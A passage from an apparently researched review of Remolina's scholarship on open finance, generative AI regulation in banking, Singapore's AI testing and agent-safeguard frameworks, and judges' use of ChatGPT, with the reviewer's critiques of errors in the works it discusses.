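In 2023 Remolina published an article in the *Banking & Finance Law Review* on the regulatory challenges of open finance, which extends data sharing beyond bank accounts and can include insurance, pensions and investments. A single app could show customers everything they own and owe. Open finance also makes supervision harder, because many countries have separate regulators for banks, insurers and securities firms. Combined data can also reveal more about customers. An insurer that sees payments to a clinic, for example, might guess that a customer is ill and raise their premium. Remolina presented the work in Leeds, Mexico City and Hawaii that year, and in December she gave a keynote on it for Asobancaria, the Colombian banking association.

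She also edited *Artificial intelligence in finance*, a 402-page book, with Gurrea-Martínez, her co-author on bank capital. The Centre launched it in Singapore in May 2023. They argue that AI could make the financial system more inclusive and competitive but also creates risks that regulators need to address (Remolina Leon and Gurrea-Martinez, 2023).

Her own chapter is about interconnectedness and financial stability, including the danger that shared models and suppliers spread failure from one firm to another. If ten banks each use a different model to judge loans, and each model has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious error in a given year, there is almost no chance that all ten banks will suffer one in the same year. If all ten rent the same model, the chance is 1 percent. A common supplier of data or computing power creates a similar danger, because one breakdown can stop many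 banks at once. A supervisor who examines each bank separately may miss this, since each one can look safe on its own. Remolina's doctoral research at the University of Zurich was about this kind of systemic risk.

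## Generative AI in banks and courts, and current posts, 2024–2026

Remolina's earlier work on AI mostly concerned systems that predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. After OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, financial firms began to use generative AI, at first for internal work. In *Generative AI in finance* (2024), Remolina tried to map the legal and ethical risks.

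She argues that each sector needs its own debate about these risks because the harm depends on how the technology is used. Bad financial advice can cost people their savings, which is much more harmful than a bad picture of a turtle. She proposes a functional approach, which in financial law usually means that rules apply to an activity regardless of who performs it or what technology they use. A bank that must give suitable investment advice would have the same duty when a chatbot gives the advice.

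### Risks for banks and gaps in the rules

A year later, Remolina's *Mapping GenAI regulation in finance and bridging the gaps* restated the risks and compared how the United States, the EU, Singapore and China regulate them. The first risk it discusses is the "financial hallucination", a false or misleading statement that a model produces about a financial matter. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that she can withdraw a one-year deposit early without a penalty when her contract imposes one.

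Staff who use a public chatbot may also expose confidential data. Small banks are more vulnerable to this because they can't afford to build their own models. Banks that rely on the same AI-written reports may all buy or sell the same assets at once. Financial regulators also lack authority over many of the companies that supply the models.

Remolina found that none of the four jurisdictions had enforceable rules designed for generative AI in finance. The United States applied existing laws, such as its ban on discrimination in lending. The EU's AI Act covers all sectors, and China's rules were more about public safety and politics than finance. Singapore had gone furthest in writing guidance for financial firms. The guidance was voluntary, though she notes firms were expected to follow it.

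She objects to general rules because the risks differ even within finance. An AI trading system could disturb a whole market, while a fraud detector poses no such immediate danger. She therefore argues that regulators should explain how banks should measure each system's importance.

The article also covers fraud, where a criminal rather than a bank may be using the AI. An employee of a Hong Kong firm transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake of the company's chief financial officer. This is authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim orders the payment, so the bank can say it followed instructions. Remolina wants regulators to reconsider how banks and customers share such losses, and in 2025 she wrote a working paper comparing ways to compensate victims.

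Her evidence for the technology's benefits is weaker. She repeats a company figure that Mastercard cut false fraud alerts by up to 200 percent, which is impossible because a reduction cannot exceed 100 percent. She also describes China's system as self-regulation, though it requires security assessments. She concludes by calling for a more harmonised approach but does not say who would draft it.

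### Singapore's testing tools

Algorithmic auditing means checking an AI system, and how an organisation uses it, against stated standards. Remolina wrote a blog post on regulating it in 2022. In her 2025 article *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions*, she argues that Singapore has turned general principles into tests that a bank can carry out. Her slides for a May 2025 talk in Luxembourg, *AI Governance and Risk Management*, describe the main tools.

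The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the industry developed the Veritas Toolkit for financial firms to apply MAS's 2018 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Its software calculates measures of fairness, displays the results and connects to a bank's own systems. For credit scoring, the toolkit combines these calculations with questions that people must answer. The slides also add an example to Remolina's earlier research on credit scoring. In one model, being male raised the likelihood of default by an average of 1.23 percent, other things being equal. Removing gender changed the weight of education in the model because the two were correlated.

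AI Verify, launched in 2022 for companies in any sector, combines standard technical tests with a checklist companies use to assess their own procedures. Project Moonshot, launched in May 2024, extends this work to generative AI. Developers can use it to run a language model through sets of test questions and to try to provoke harmful answers.

Project MindForge started as a guide to risks rather than as testing software. Its 2023 white paper sorts the risks of generative AI in finance into seven areas, including fairness, cybersecurity and legal compliance, and covers them from a system's design through its use. Its recommended safeguards include human involvement and checks on outside suppliers.

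Remolina recognises that the tools are voluntary, that larger or more fragmented countries may struggle to copy them, and that audits have no universally accepted standard. Independent checks matter more because customers can't always check for themselves. In 2021, for example, Singapore's data protection regulator treated HSBC's automated assessments of whether people were suitable for a credit card as opinion data, which the bank could withhold.

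She also wants audits to cover people and organisations, because the way staff interpret a result can matter as much as the result. Suppose a model assesses 100 equally reliable loan applicants from each of two groups and approves 80 in both. Officers then review the rejections and reverse 10 in the first group but only 2 in the second. The bank has now approved 90 people from one group and 82 from the other, but a test of the model alone would find no difference. An auditor would also have to examine the officers' decisions and ask who is allowed to overrule the system or switch it off.

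### MAS and AI agents in 2026

AI agents can carry out tasks, such as making payments, as well as produce text. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on managing AI risks. The draft covered generative AI and agents and gave firms 12 months to adapt, as shown in summaries by the law firms Linklaters (*Singapore*) and Bird & Bird (*Singapore*). While MAS reviewed the responses, the MindForge consortium produced a toolkit with a practical handbook and case studies, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*.

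Remolina had ended her slides by asking whether banks and their technology suppliers should share responsibility. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines MAS issued in October 2026 make financial firms accountable for the AI in their services even when another company built or runs it. MAS guidelines are not law, but they carry more weight than a voluntary toolkit because the regulator can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risks.

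An audit every few months can't stop an AI agent from making a bad payment. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposed framework for checking an agent's actions before they happen. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have tested it in areas including payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

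For example, a company might let an agent pay suppliers up to S$10,000 at a time. If the agent proposes a payment of S$50,000, a checkpoint compares this with the limit and records the attempt before any money moves. SAFR also covers when a person has to step in, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, spoke about AI agents in his November 2026 keynote, *Advancing the Future of Finance*. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* that he warned customers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts. MAS instead plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank verify an agent and see what the customer has authorised it to do. Replacing shared login details with a protocol resembles the move from screen scraping to APIs in Remolina's open banking paper.

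### Five judges and a chatbot

Remolina also studied generative AI in courts. *Artificial intelligence at the bench* (Socol de la Osa and Remolina, 2024) examines five cases from 2023 in which judges consulted ChatGPT. David Socol de la Osa, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, researched the Latin American cases, while Remolina, who trained in Colombia, covered India and Singapore. The article appeared in December 2024 in *Data & Policy*, where she had served on the editorial board since 2022.

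The first case was a Colombian dispute over whether a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment. Judge Juan Manuel Padilla released his ruling on 30 January 2023 and published his exchange with ChatGPT. He asked four questions:

1. Is an autistic child exempt from the fees that patients pay towards therapy?
2. Should a court grant a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, in such a case?
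3. Can the fees be a barrier to health care?
4. Has the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of children in similar cases?

All four answers favoured the child. Padilla said he had checked the information, ChatGPT had not replaced his own judgment, and he had used it to save time in writing. But his questions covered the main legal issues in the case. In the article's summary, the first answer relies on Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan. Colombia's main statute on the right to health, also from 2015, is Law 1751, so either ChatGPT or the summary may have the wrong number. Socol de la Osa and Remolina don't comment on this.

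Ten days later, another Colombian judge, María Victoria Quiñones, used ChatGPT to plan a virtual-world hearing in a traffic services contractor's lawsuit against the national police. She asked it what an avatar is, how to verify participants' identities, and how to check that an avatar is authentic. These questions had less to do with who should win, but a poor answer could have let an impostor take part. The hearing took place on 15 February in Meta's virtual meeting software and was streamed on YouTube. When the article appeared, no other Colombian judge had held such a hearing.

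In Peru, Judge Frank Paul Flores García used ChatGPT in March 2023 to divide the cost of supporting a child in proportion to the parents' incomes. If one parent earns three times as much as the other, for example, the first pays 75 percent. A calculator can do this, and anyone can check the result. The problem was that he didn't disclose his prompt or ChatGPT's answer. He gave only a link to his private chat, which readers couldn't open.

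Two days later, Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, the president of Mexico's highest electoral court, consulted ChatGPT on his phone about a case under discussion. The judges had to decide whether the phrase "you know who" in a party's advertisement referred to President Andrés Manuel López Obrador. ChatGPT quickly linked the phrase to him, and Rodríguez argued that the lower court should have examined the context too. Another judge, Vargas, objected that the court's decisions should not come to depend on ChatGPT's answers.

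In India, Judge Anoop Chitkara was considering bail for a man accused of murder and rioting. He asked ChatGPT about the case law on bail after an attack involving cruelty, to test whether he was relying too heavily on his past view. The answer was general and did not discuss Indian precedents. He refused bail and said he had consulted ChatGPT only for a broader picture.

### Four official approaches

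Socol de la Osa and Remolina contrast these individual decisions with four official approaches:

- **Specific guidance.** In December 2023, Britain allowed judges to use AI but advised against it for legal research and analysis. New Zealand told them not to enter confidential information into chatbots, but did not require them to disclose their use.
- **General rules.** The EU relies on its AI Act, and the Council of Europe has a non-binding charter on AI in courts from 2018.
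- **Building a system.** Singapore is working with Harvey, an American company, on a tool for its small claims tribunal, which hears about 10,000 cases a year.
- **A temporary ban.** Canada's Federal Court ruled out AI in judgments and orders until it had consulted the public.

The AI Act lists AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so the article is wrong to say that the Act does not explicitly target courts. The Singaporean tool it describes explains rights and procedures to users and estimates what they could claim, but the introduction wrongly presents Singapore as automating judicial decisions. Remolina wrote about Singapore's courts again in a chapter for a 2025 book from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

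### Safeguards before and during use

The two authors' first set of safeguards applies before a court adopts a system. The court system would check whether it has the money and expertise, and consult judges, lawyers and the public. An independent body would license the system after examining its data, fairness, security and ability to explain its answers. The law would make developers responsible for defective systems and judges responsible for how they use them. The authors add that judges need to learn to write good prompts.

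The second set applies to judges using AI at work. Judges would receive training, and the amount of checking would depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A judge would normally tell the parties before using AI, and the parties could challenge its output on appeal. In the most serious cases, the parties could refuse its use. There would also be regular audits.

Under these rules, Padilla would have had to tell the family and the insurer about ChatGPT in advance and check its answers closely. Flores García's arithmetic would need only a quick check, though he would still have to disclose that he used AI. The rules for judges seem more practical than the licensing plan. A poor court system may not be able to afford an independent licensing body, as the authors partly recognise, and a licence wouldn't stop a judge from using AI on a phone. Checking the answers could still take up much of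 the time that AI saves.

### The evidence and Colombia's ruling

In five cases, judges disclosed that they had used ChatGPT. These cases do not show how often judges use it, and none shows that it led to a wrong decision. Judges who hide their use may be less careful, so the risks could be larger than these examples suggest.

The article also wrongly describes ChatGPT as open-source and able to access all information on the internet. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's models private, and in early 2023 the chatbot answered from its training rather than by searching the web. These errors affect the article's advice that courts should use closed collections of trusted data instead of open-source systems. A court can combine the two by running an open model on its own computers and connecting it to a trusted collection of laws and judgments, which would help keep case files confidential.

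Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed Padilla's decision in ruling T-323 of August 2024. It found that he had not violated due process, because he had reasoned out his decision before he used ChatGPT. But it held that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges should be open about using it and verify what it produces. It ordered the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, to issue guidelines, and the Council did so that December.

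The article came out four months after the ruling but still describes Colombia as having no guidance on AI in judicial decisions. The ruling supports the article's case for disclosure and verification. It also suggests that a judge can lawfully use even a general chatbot, without the licensing system the article proposes.

### Current posts and the Zurich doctorate

Remolina is an assistant professor at SMU and has also been deputy director of its Centre for Commercial Law in Asia since July 2025. She was a visiting scholar at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics in 2025. Her Yong Pung How Fellowship, worth S$30,000, ran from September 2025 to August 2026 at the Centre for Digital Law. It supported research on Asian "super apps", which combine financial services with others such as shopping or transport.

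Her January 2026 CV from Singapore Management University also lists her as an affiliate of the Swiss Fintech Innovation Lab at the University of Zurich and a research collaborator at National Taiwan University. She is an academic member of the European Corporate Governance Institute.

Her doctoral thesis at Zurich, *Redefining Systemic Risk in the FinTech Era*, consists of three papers on how trouble can spread through the financial system. Her advisers are Stefan Zeisberger, a finance scholar, and Marco Dell'Erba, a law professor. Singapore Management University's profile still listed her as a doctoral candidate in May 2026.

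The first paper is about cloud computing, a shared service that many banks depend on. The second is about runs in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain handle lending and trading without a bank. Such a program might automatically sell a borrower's collateral when its price falls, which can push the price down further and trigger more sales. No central bank stands ready to lend to the program. The third paper is about AI and systemic risk, which was also the subject of her 2023 book chapter.

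In November 2025, the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* accepted her article on the move from open banking to banking-as-a-service, for publication in 2026. When an app provides banking services through a bank, it can be unclear which of them has to help customers if something goes wrong. When Synapse, an American company that connected apps with banks, went bankrupt in 2024, its records did not match the banks' and many customers lost access to their money.

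She also had two co-edited books due in 2026. One is a handbook on the law of decentralised finance, with Jason Grant-Allen, for Edward Elgar. The other is a Routledge volume on AI governance in Singapore, India and China, with Jane Loo and Sharanya Shanmugan. She has continued to write about bank capital, with working papers on its use in climate policy and on Switzerland's capital reform.
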